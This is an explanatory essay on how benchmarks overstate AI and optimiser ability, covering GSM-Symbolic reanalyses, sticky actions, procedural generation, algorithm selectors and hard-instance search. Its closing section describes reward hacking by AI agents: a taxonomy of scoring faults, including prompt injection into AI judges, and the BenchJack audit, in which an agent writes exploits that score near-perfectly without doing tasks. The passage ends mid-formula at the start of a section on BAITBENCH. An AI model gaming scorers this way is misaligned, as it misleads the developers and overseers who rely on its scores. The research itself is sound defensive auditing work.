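*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2024) treats both the original and variant scores as uncertain. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the variants and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results, those for Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b, may come from a copying error. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' published table, each model has exactly the same variant score and standard deviation as its instruction-tuned version. Gemma-7b appeared to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, but when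 other researchers reran it, it scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants.

Pairing each original with the variants of its own template gives a sharper test. A template that is hard for a model lowers both scores, so differences between templates cancel out of the gap. Let q again be the model's chance of solving a random instance of a template. With k templates and n variants of each, and if the originals are just ordinary instances, the standard error of the gap is

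√(E[q(1 − q)](1 + 1/n)/k),

where E is the average over templates. Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 templates and has a 25% chance on each of the other 20. It averages 85%, and with 50 variants per template the standard error is 2.0 points. If it had an 85% chance on every template, pairing would not help, and the standard error would stay at 3.6.

For Phi-3-mini, we can use the 50 variant sets to estimate how much pairing reduces the standard error of the gap. Each set contains one instance of every template, as the original set does, so if the original questions are no easier or harder for the model than the variants, the original set should score like a 51st variant set. The standard error of the gap is then about 3.0 points, and the observed gap is 1.4 times that.

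A test this small can also miss real inflation. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) puts the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 3.0 points, that is 8.4 points, which is larger than most of the gaps in GSM-Symbolic.

### A reanalysis of 20 open models

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between groups of related observations. For a question from template t,

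log(odds of a correct answer) = a + bV + uₜ.

V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The random effect uₜ lets each template have its own difficulty, so b measures the difference between originals and variants of the same template. The odds ratio is eᵇ. Gemma-2-9b's odds ratio is 0.43, so if it had an 80% chance of solving an original (odds of 4 to 1), its chance of solving a variant would be about 63%. To test significance, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random with replacement, refitted the model, and repeated this 2,000 times. They resampled whole templates because the 50 versions of a problem are not independent.

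Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change under the original prompt, and all eight did worse on the variants.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | p-value | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
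| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | < 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if no model had changed. Długosz and colleagues therefore also report p-values with the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest by 20, the next by 19, and so on. Only Phi-2 remains significant, and the corrected p-values of the other seven are 0.25 or higher. Similarly, in *MathConstruct* (2025), one of 12 models, o1-mini, scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points lower on rephrased problems, a drop that is significant as a single test but not after correction for 12.

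The correction guards against even one false alarm, so it doesn't show that the other seven effects are zero. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, but all 20 answered the same 100 originals, so these declines are weaker evidence of a common cause than 19 independent declines would be. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled seven models from different families, they found only weak evidence of a general decline. Even a real general decline would not establish memorisation, because harder variants would also lower every model's score.

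The average gap is also only a rough measure of memorization, which probably affects some questions and not others. It would be more suspicious if a model solved a template's original question but almost none of 50 new versions. Phi-2's accuracy on originals and variants differed by more than 80 points on 9 templates. But that count includes gaps in either direction, and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the one model that did better on the variants, had 7 such templates.

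The new scores often differ from those of Mirzadeh and colleagues, by up to 22 points on the originals and 27 on the variants. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model files may have changed since the first study, or that the prompts differed slightly.

### Did the variants have harder numbers?

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that one published template could not generate the question it was based on. In the original question, a boy has 62 toys, made up of 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, so there are 14 balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200. One variant requires the same reasoning but harder arithmetic, with 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings out of 238 toys, which leaves 90 balls.

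Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much this matters from two models' accuracy at plain addition. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, compared with 86.6% with ranges close to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9-point gap that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported for the model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template.

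Długosz and colleagues examined the whole set. Their measure of number size, γ, is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a question, so it rises by 1 when one number becomes ten times as large. For the toy question, γ is 5.1 in the original and 7.4 in the variant above. They also used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test to compare the individual numbers in originals and variants. The variants' numbers tended to be larger, with a K-S statistic of 0.12 (p < 0.001). This means that at the cut-off where the two distributions differed most, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

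Adding γ to the mixed model made the gap nonsignificant for four of the eight models: Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it. This does not mean that number size explains all four gaps. On the log-odds scale, the adjustment removed about half of Phi-3.5-mini's effect and two fifths of Mistral's, but only about a fifth of each Gemma model's. The Gemma effects lost significance mainly because they had been close to the threshold. For Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, the adjustment slightly increased the estimated effect.

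Number size is also only a rough measure of arithmetic difficulty. It doesn't reflect the added difficulty of fractions and decimals, or that dividing two numbers is harder than adding them. Harder calculations could therefore explain some of the remaining gap.

### Changing the prompt

The original prompt gives a model eight solved examples in a standard style. Długosz and colleagues tried four other styles on the eight affected models. Two used ordinary language. One of these reworded the solutions, and the other put the given quantities, the goal and the solution under separate headings. The remaining two styles asked for a Python program, one with similar headings and one without, and the computer then did the arithmetic.

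For five of the eight models, the gap was not significant under any of the four new prompts. For the other three, it was significant only in some cases: Phi-2 with both ordinary-language prompts, Gemma-2b with the reworded one, and Phi-3.5-mini with the simpler programming prompt (p = 0.0495).

The original questions appeared word for word under every prompt, so a model that had memorised the answers could have recognised the questions each time. A gap that occurs with only one prompt is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation. But the standard examples are public too, and a familiar format might help a model recall what it has seen. Długosz and colleagues suspect learnt patterns in Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, though they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting.

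A gap can remain even when it is no longer statistically significant. With the reworded examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-9b still scored 5.5 points lower on the variants than on the originals. With the same prompt, Llama-3-8B's score on the originals fell from 55% to 21%, partly because it left many answers empty, so its smaller gap is hard to interpret.

Phi-2 is a more informative case because its 20-point gap disappeared with the simpler programming prompt, when it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. Its original score of 60% therefore did not overstate how often it could turn such a problem into the right calculation, though it may have overstated how often it could also do the arithmetic without help. Whether the score was inflated depends on which of these skills the test is supposed to measure.

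### The original authors' reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues responded to Ivanova and colleagues in a revised version of their paper. The reply does not cover the later mixed-model analysis. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that, whatever names a school problem contains, someone who understands it always solves it and someone who does not understand it always fails. In the formula above, q would then be 0 or 1 for every template, so the standard error would be zero and any gap would count as evidence. They show that Gemma2-9b does not behave this way even when only the names change.

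This is a reasonable test of whether a model is perfectly reliable, but not of whether its original score was inflated. A model that makes occasional mistakes will fail it even if it has never seen the questions, and those mistakes can lower the original score as easily as the variant score.

They reply that the slightly wider number ranges did not make the arithmetic too hard. They acknowledge that more of the final answers have three digits, but say that modern models handle such numbers well. Their claim that the range does not increase significantly was about the answers, while Długosz and colleagues measured the numbers in the questions.

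They also checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's responses and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a four-step solution rises from 4.3% to 6.6%. That could account for about 2 points of the model's 7.9-point gap, so arithmetic errors probably explain only a small part of it, though they may explain more for weaker models.

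### Faulty variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added irrelevant clauses. Chance cannot explain these drops, which Ivanova and colleagues confirmed were significant for all 25 models. But the drops might have occurred because the added clauses were ambiguous.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new version of this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and judged only 117 (12.4%) to be irrelevant. For example, it accepted a bulk discount that did not apply to the quantity in the question, but rejected a second price from "last month" because a reader might wonder which price to use. On the 117 accepted questions,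 accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that ambiguity can produce a large gap, but it doesn't prove that the 2024 questions were equally ambiguous. The filtering was done by a language model, which may have removed clauses that mislead language models but not people. A second model accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, but the drops on the clauses it accepted were still indistinguishable from zero.

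### When only solved questions are altered

Altering only the questions that a model got right can lower its score even if it hasn't memorised any answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 30% chance in the other half. On average, it solves 60% of the test, and three quarters of the solved problems come from the easier half. If it attempts the solved problems again, unchanged, it will average 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. Variants of exactly the same difficulty would also average 75%, and the drop from 100% could be mistaken for evidence of memorisation. This effect is called regression to the mean. Researchers can account for it by running the original questions again and comparing the score on the variants with the new score.

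*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes such a comparison for Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text. The researchers took 20 MATH problems that Minerva had solved by majority vote over many attempts, and altered each one. They compared accuracy over 64 sampled solutions before and after the change, so the originals did not automatically score 100%. The samples for the originals should be new, because reusing the samples from which the problems were chosen would leave some of the selection bias.

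With small changes to the wording or numbers, Minerva's accuracy was not clearly higher on the original problems. Larger changes lowered accuracy somewhat, but the researchers did not treat this as obvious evidence of memorisation, because they found it harder to keep the difficulty constant. In one original problem, Jenny doubles her free throws at each practice and makes 48 at the fifth, so she made 3 at the first. The version with new numbers has her tripling them and making 54 at the third. That takes two divisions instead of four, so it may be easier. A larger rewrite replaces Jenny with a male tennis player and adds the irrelevant detail that he practised ten times. With only 20 problems, differences like these could hide a moderate effect of memorisation or be mistaken for one.

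Other ways of choosing items by outcome cause the same problem. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that a detector can appear to find inflation in a clean model if researchers measure accuracy on the same items they used to fit the detector. It recommends using held-out items instead.

### Subtracting the gap of a control model

Even a large, carefully paired test cannot separate memorisation from harder variants if it covers only one model. A stronger design adds a control model that is known not to have seen the originals and calculates

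(target's original score − target's variant score) − (control's original score − control's variant score).

Suppose the target model scores 88% on the original and 80% on the variant, while the control model scores 85% and 80%. The target drops 8 points and the control drops 5, so only 3 points need further explanation. Chance matters more in this comparison because the 3-point difference includes the uncertainty in both models' scores.

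The subtraction assumes that the two models would have had the same gap if neither had seen the originals. Larger numbers, unclear wording and the prompt format must therefore affect both models about equally, which is unlikely if their abilities are very different. Suppose neither model has memorised anything and the variants halve each model's odds of success. A model at 95% falls to 90.5%, while one at 60% falls to 42.9%. Subtracting the weaker model's 17.1-point gap from the stronger model's 4.5-point gap gives −12.6 points, when the correct result is zero. Comparing log-odds would give zero in this example, but choosing models of similar ability is safer.

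Few models can serve as clean controls, because their training data must have ended before the benchmark's release. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* examines data on 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model's training data ended after the release, so there was no clean control. Older models are more likely to be clean, but they are usually weaker.

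*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses about 20 reference models, so it does not need one closely matched control. It tests each reference model on the originals and the variants, then fits a smooth curve that predicts the original score from the variant score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the variants, so the curve predicts 37% on the originals. The model actually scores 72%, which is 35 points higher than predicted. The raw gap between its two scores is only 12 points because the variants are easier, which hides most of the inflation.

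When Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated models, the method detected 89% of those that had memorised specific wording. They could not guarantee that the reference models were uncontaminated, and contamination in those models raises the predicted score, which makes false positives less likely but can hide real inflation. If every model has gained equally from leaked questions, the method will not flag any of them. But a model that is unusually bad at arithmetic could look contaminated if the variants have larger numbers.

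Researchers who can train a model can create their own control group. Shihab and colleagues continued training a small model on 200 items from a question-answering benchmark and held out 200 others. Because the model might have seen the benchmark earlier, they claim to measure only the effect of the additional exposure. Assigning items randomly would make the two groups comparable apart from chance differences.

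All of these comparisons also assume that learning the originals does not help with the variants. *CleanScore* (2026) reports an experiment in which this assumption failed. Training a model on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions raised its accuracy on that wording from 46.0% to 61.0%, and on new wordings of the same questions from 48.5% to 57.0%. Some of the second increase may be the benefit of ordinary practice. But someone who tested the model only after training would have found a gap of 4 points between the two wordings, even though training had raised its score on the originals by 15.

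## Can a system learn the generator instead of the skill?

An instance generator is a fixed program that produces only certain kinds of problems. A system trained on its output can learn patterns that all its instances share but other problems lack. The system will then score well on new instances from the same generator and worse on problems from other sources. It has overfitted to the generator, even if it hasn't memorised any instances.

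### Memorised Atari games

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to collect rewards by trial and error. In the 2010s, researchers often tested agents on Atari 2600 games through a platform called the Arcade Learning Environment. The console had no source of random numbers and each game began in the same state, so the same series of moves always produced the same result. An agent could get a high score by repeating a memorised series of moves without using any information from the screen.

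*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tests this with an algorithm called the Brute. The Brute records the sequences of moves it has tried, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The proposed remedy, sticky actions, gives the game a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the agent's new move and repeating the previous one. If a memorised sequence switches moves 20 times, the chance that every switch takes effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for the delays. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses moves from the screen image.

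| Average score, without → with sticky actions | The Brute | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute would have ranked first on Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it came last on every game.

The research toolkit *Dopamine* (2018) uses sticky actions by default. They typically lowered scores in its tests, but the newer method Rainbow still beat DQN. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), many researchers still relied on an older remedy, which starts each game with a random number of idle moves. This changes the starting point but leaves the rest of the game deterministic, so an agent can still exploit a perfectly timed series of moves.

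### How many levels are enough?

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) cite a study in which agents memorised particular maze levels despite sticky actions and random starts. To measure this kind of overfitting, they built CoinRun, a game that generates each level from a seed. A character starts on the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin on the far right.

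Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents, each on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels. They gave a ninth agent a new level every time, about two million in total. All nine trained for the same 256 million steps, so only the variety of levels differed. They then tested all nine on unseen levels from the same generator.

Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on unseen levels than on their training levels. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agent trained on unlimited levels did best on unseen ones. Agents also overfit with up to about 4,000 training levels in a harder version of the game, which had several coins scattered across the level. When agents had 500 training levels, adding random moves during training improved their results on unseen levels more than any of the standard methods against overfitting.

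*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the approach to 16 games, known as Procgen. By 2022, the common practice was to train on the first 200 levels of each game and test on the full range, as *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. This setup is designed to test how well an agent generalises from few levels. These experiments used small networks that learned each game from scratch, so the figure of 4,000 levels is weak evidence about current AI systems.

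They also test only whether agents have memorised levels. In CoinRun, the coin is always on the far right, so an agent that has learned to run right and avoid obstacles does as well as one that looks for the coin, even across two million levels. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier work by Justesen and colleagues, who found that agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced their training levels.

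### Why an algorithm selector can look too good

Numerical optimisation has a similar problem with algorithm selectors, which are programs that predict which optimiser will do best on a problem, typically from the problem's landscape features. Researchers often train and test selectors on instances of BBOB's 24 functions.

Researchers can split BBOB in two ways to train and test an algorithm selector. They can train it on 23 functions and test it on the remaining one, which usually gives poor results because BBOB's designers chose the functions to pose different difficulties. They can also train it on some instances of all 24 functions and test it on other instances. The selector then usually does much better, but it may only be recognising each function and looking up the best optimiser for it. For example, if it learns what Rastrigin's features look like and which optimiser does best on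 Rastrigin, it can choose correctly on a new Rastrigin instance.

Shifts and rotations hide the location of the optimum from an optimiser, but they often leave enough of the landscape unchanged for a selector to identify the function. *MA-BBOB* therefore warns that splitting by instance is likely to overestimate a selector's performance.

### How MA-BBOB blends functions

The MA-BBOB generator creates problems between the 24 originals by blending them. For a point x, it calculates

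f(x) = R⁻¹( Σ wᵢ Rᵢ( Fᵢ(x − x_opt + oᵢ) − Fᵢ(oᵢ) ) ).

Here Fᵢ is an instance of the i-th BBOB function, oᵢ is the location of its optimum, and wᵢ is its weight in the blend. The weights add up to 1. Adding oᵢ − x_opt to x moves every function's optimum to x_opt, and subtracting Fᵢ(oᵢ) makes every function's lowest value 0.

BBOB functions can differ in scale by several orders of magnitude, so the generator blends their logarithms:

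Rᵢ(y) = (max(log₁₀ y, −8) + 8) / sᵢ and R⁻¹(v) = 10^(10v − 8).

The constants sᵢ, which range from 9.0 to 20.4, make the functions' scales more alike. Suppose two functions have equal weights and sᵢ = 10, and their values at some point are 100 and 0.01. Then Rᵢ is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The average is 0.8, so the blend's value is 10⁰ = 1. An ordinary average would be about 50, and almost all of it would come from the first function.

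To choose the weights, the generator draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each function and subtracts 0.85, or the third-highest number if that is lower. It sets negative results to 0 and rescales the rest. Blends contain 3.6 functions on average. Without the subtraction, all 24 would contribute, and the generator would almost never produce a problem with a single valley.

MA-BBOB draws the optimum, x_opt, uniformly from the search box, which removes BBOB's bias toward certain locations. But the large shifts this can require may push much of a function out of the box and bring in parts that were originally outside, some of which rise very steeply.

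The blends have regularities of their own. The generator's designers examined 1,000 of them and found that many clustered together in their landscape features and almost none resembled the linear slope or the ellipsoid. The mix of problems affects which optimisers look good. *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models* (Dietrich, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on two-variable problems, the optimiser Cobyla beat a version of CMA-ES on 59 of 120 BBOB instances but on only 395 of 11,800 blends (3.3%). Neither figure measures how often Cobyla would win on users' own problems.

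### Which training problems help a selector?

Dietrich and colleagues used these 11,920 problems, and another 11,920 with five variables, to study how the choice of training problems affects a selector. They ran eight optimisers on every problem. One of them, a version of CMA-ES, was best on 56% of the two-variable problems, which left a selector little room for improvement, so they had the selector choose among the other seven.

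They scored a selector by how much of the possible improvement it achieved. A score of 0% means it does no better than always using the optimiser with the best average, and 100% means it picks the best optimiser for every problem. They compared selectors trained on BBOB instances, on random samples of the 11,920 problems, and on samples chosen to have landscape features as diverse as possible.

Every selector trained on 120 two-variable problems scored 100% on those problems. On other problems, the selector trained on BBOB never beat the best single optimiser. *MA-BBOB* reported a similar result from an earlier test on 1,000 five-variable blends.

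Training on random samples worked better than training on diverse ones. Even 24 random problems gave an average score of 4% on the remaining problems, whereas the diverse samples needed at least 120 problems to give any improvement. But the diverse samples gave better results when the test problems were also diverse. Dietrich and colleagues concluded that matching the distributions of the training and test problems matters more than having diverse training problems. A mismatch hurt performance less when the training set was larger.

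This makes practical use harder, because people who need an optimiser often don't know the distribution of their problems, and may have only one. The experiment is also a fairly easy test of transfer, because in a two-dimensional summary of the landscape features, nearly all the blends lay within the region spanned by the original BBOB functions.

In the earlier test, a selector given the generator's blending weights chose optimisers better than one given landscape features. Real problems have no such weights, so this approach can't be used to choose an optimiser in practice, but the result shows how much useful information the features miss.

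### Algorithms written by a language model

Language models can now write optimisers, and researchers can use a benchmark to choose which ones to keep. Li, van Stein and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMEA-BO*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash write complete programs for Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model of a function to decide where to evaluate it next. They scored each program on 10 five-variable BBOB functions, then asked Gemini to improve or combine the best programs. Each run produced up to 100 programs.

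This process could select programs that exploit BBOB, so Li and colleagues left out some functions with predictable optima. They then tested the best programs on new instances of all 24 functions, with up to 40 variables. The table compares two of these programs, ATRBO and TREvol, with HEBO, the strongest of four established methods. Higher scores are better, but the first row uses a different scale from the rest.

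| Number of variables | ATRBO | TREvol | HEBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 0.426 | 0.420 | 0.415 |
| 20 | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| 40 | 0.365 | 0.378 | 0.372 |

The scores are based on the logarithm of the error, averaged over the run, so we can convert score differences into error ratios. HEBO's typical error was about 1.9 times ATRBO's with five variables, the setting used for selection, and about 1.5 times with 10. With 40 variables, ATRBO's error was larger than HEBO's, so its advantage was partly specific to the selection setting. TREvol's advantage was smaller but carried over to larger problems, with HEBO's error about 1.2 to 1.3 times as large throughout.

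Because all these tests used BBOB functions, Li and colleagues also tried the programs on Bayesmark, a suite in which an optimiser tunes the settings of machine learning models, and on some synthetic tuning tasks. Each optimiser had 30 evaluations per task. The generated programs were competitive on several types of model, but LLAMBO, which uses a language model throughout the search, was clearly better at tuning decision trees and random forests. Li and colleagues suggest that LLAMBO's language model had memorised settings that generally work well for these common methods.

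The programs therefore learned something useful outside BBOB, though they did not outperform established methods on every kind of task. Gemini's training data may also have included material about BBOB and existing optimisers, and testing on new instances does not rule out an advantage from that knowledge.

### When generated instances are too easy

A generator can also mislead when its typical instance is easy. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) gives the example of the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. If the distances are random numbers from a fixed range and can differ by direction, the problem becomes easier as the number of cities grows. A solver's success on thousands of cities may then be due to the random distances.

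Satisfiability has a similar trap. When each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, the hardest formulas tend to have about 4.27 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, a solution is usually easy to find, and with far more, a contradiction tends to appear sooner.

Training a generator on existing problems does not necessarily help. In *Are Your Generated Instances Truly Useful?*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such generators on mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. They compared 11 structural features of the generated and original problems, then solved both sets with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The table shows the results for combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of goods.

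| Source of problems | Structural similarity to originals (1 = identical) | Average number of subproblems Gurobi explored |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | – | 18.5 |
| DIG-MILP | 0.860 | 34.3 |
| ACM-MILP | 0.889 | 6,556 |

The problems from ACM-MILP looked slightly more like the originals, but Gurobi explored about 350 times as many subproblems on them as on the originals. A developer who checked only the structural features could tune a solver on problems far harder than the originals.

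### Searching for hard instances

Fravel and colleagues propose to search for hard instances directly. They represent an instance as a list of numbers, such as the distances between cities, and have an optimiser change the numbers to make a solver as slow as possible. The optimisers include CMA-ES and Differential Evolution, which are usually compared on benchmarks rather than used to create them.

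The search starts at a size where a random instance takes about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Twenty optimisers each get two runs of 15,000 instances, and the most successful kinds get five more runs of 100,000 instances. Fravel and colleagues tested the method on four problems and compared the results with random searches over at least as many instances.

| Problem | Size | Solving time of hardest instance found by guided search (seconds) | Solving time of hardest random instance (seconds) |
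|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 200 variables, 1,000 clauses | 12.0 | 0.47 |
| Travelling salesperson | 20 cities | 8.0 | 0.79 |
| Hamiltonian cycle (a tour along a graph's lines through every point) | 20 points | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Flow shop (scheduling jobs on a series of machines) | 10 jobs, 5 machines | 238.6 | 4.5 |

The guided searches used more computing time than the random ones, because hard instances take longer to evaluate. But the instances they found were also hard compared with established benchmarks. The 20-city problem took 3.6 times as long to solve as the hardest of 58 classical problems with up to 300 cities. A second satisfiability formula from the search took 11.1 seconds to solve and was harder than 78% of the 498 competition formulas of similar size. Formulas and city problems that experts had designed to be difficult were often harder than the ones the search found.

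A search for hard instances can also overfit. Concorde, a travelling salesperson solver, makes random choices that depend on a seed. One instance took 10.0 seconds with the seeds used during the search but 1.3 seconds with new ones. Fravel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting times on seeds that the search did not use, as the table does for the travelling salesperson and Hamiltonian cycle problems.

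Hardness can also be specific to a solver. The 12.0 seconds for satisfiability is the time of the fastest of three solvers, but a fourth, march, needed only 0.63 seconds. When Fravel and colleagues included march in a new search, they found a formula that took each of the four solvers at least 1.36 seconds. No instance can be hard for every program, because a program could store the answer, as Weber's lookup solver did for the SMT-LIB problems.

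Fravel and colleagues want researchers to report the hardest instances found for their own solver alongside standard benchmark results. These instances show how badly a solver can do, which random instances may not reveal, but they give little information about its speed on ordinary instances. The four case studies used about 184,000 processor-hours, mostly to validate the method. Fravel and colleagues estimate that the recommended procedure would take a few hundred to a few thousand hours per problem.

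### When a diagnostic becomes training material

GSM-Symbolic began as a way to expose language models that had memorised school maths questions, but its templates can also produce training data. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 problem generators, each with a program that checks answers. The library includes a version of GSM-Symbolic and can supply almost unlimited problems for both testing and reinforcement learning.

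Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, used that version to train Llama 3.1 8B for problems on which it gets five attempts. They compared training a single version of the model to make all five attempts with training five versions to make one attempt each. After training on 2,000 questions, they tested both approaches on 1,000 random instances. The five versions solved 90.4% of the instances in at least one attempt, compared with 85.5% for the single version.

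Training and test questions came from the same fixed set of templates. If there were 100 of them, as in the original GSM-Symbolic, the model practised each about 20 times. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, since both had the same practice, but the scores no longer measure what GSM-Symbolic was designed to measure.

The answer to the template about peeling and sautéing shrimps is always n/p + (n/b)·t. A model trained on this template with many different numbers can learn to apply the formula whenever it recognises the story. New numbers then test little more than its arithmetic. Developers would have to keep some templates out of training to test whether the model could work out the formula for an unfamiliar story.

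Two other tasks in the same study show how a generator can produce many questions with few distinct answers. One is Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid with 12 of the 16 cells empty. Only 288 valid completed grids exist. The last stage of training alone used 10,000 puzzles, so each completed grid would have been the answer about 35 times if the generator chose them evenly. A model could learn the list of grids and look for one that fits the clues, but this would not help it solve 9 × 9 Sudoku. The single version solved only 41% of puzzles per attempt, so it had not fully mastered this shortcut.

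In the other task, two islanders each make a statement, and the model must work out whether each one always tells the truth or always lies. There are only four possible answers, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. Five versions of a model that together always gave all four answers would score 100% without using any logic.

Mahajan and colleagues' five versions solved 93.2% of these puzzles in at least one attempt, slightly more than the single version's 90.6%, but their average accuracy per attempt was much lower, at 39.8% compared with 56.8%. Some of their advantage may have come from spreading guesses across the four possible answers, which would help less with larger groups of islanders.

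Developers hope that training on many different generators will teach skills that transfer. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 generators designed to teach reasoning rather than to get answers efficiently. For example, a model practises sorting a list by reasoning, although an ordinary program could do it faster and more reliably. A wide range of generators makes it harder to succeed with shortcuts that work on only one of them. Testing whether the skills transfer requires problems from generators the model did not train on, and problems that no generator produced, rather than new instances from the same 400.

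## Which exploits survive when every instance is new?

An instance generator changes a benchmark's questions but usually leaves its scoring code unchanged. For example, a generator might make a new list of numbers for every test and ask for the list in ascending order. If the scoring script checks only that the output is in ascending order, an empty list passes every time, and generating more lists doesn't fix the faulty check.

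AI agents have more such opportunities than models that only answer questions, because agents can run programs and edit files during the test. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system raises its score without doing the intended work.

### Three kinds of scoring fault

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of reward hacking and sorts their causes into eight classes. Four of these involve poor separation between the agent and the scorer. The agent may work in the same environment as the scoring code, have permissions it does not need, supply data that the scorer runs as code, or have access to results that the scorer trusts. Another class covers answers that the agent can find during the test.

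The remaining three classes are weak checks. A scorer may accept text that only loosely matches the answer, give credit without examining the work, or rely on an AI judge that treats part of an agent's response as instructions.

### The BenchJack audit

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported using an automated tool called BenchJack to audit ten popular agent benchmarks. The tool directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark calculates its scores, look for the eight classes of fault, and write a program that scores as high as possible without solving the tasks. The program must go through the benchmark's official scoring process and can use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

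BenchJack found 219 faults and built a working exploit for all ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the exploit achieved a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied, it worked on fewer than 90% of tasks.

Most of the faults affected either one task or the whole benchmark. A fault in shared scoring code matters most, because a single exploit then works on every task, including those not yet written. NetArena, a network management benchmark that its designers call dynamic, had both kinds of fault. It had published the answers to 5,000 questions, and replacing the questions would make those answers useless. But its main fault was that the scoring code handled data from the agent unsafely, which new questions would not fix.

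Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The exploitable share of tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced that share to under 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop computing. Some of the others had problems that a patch could not fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

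A share of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, though some may still exist. The high scores before the repairs measure what a determined attacker who has studied the scoring code can do. Ordinary models may never try this, so those scores don't show that published results are inflated.

### How often do models cheat without being told to?

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven AI agents prediction tasks that contained a planted shortcut. In one task, each record has 50 measurements and a label for its source, such as a particular user. The agent has to predict a value

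y = βᵀx + b + noise,

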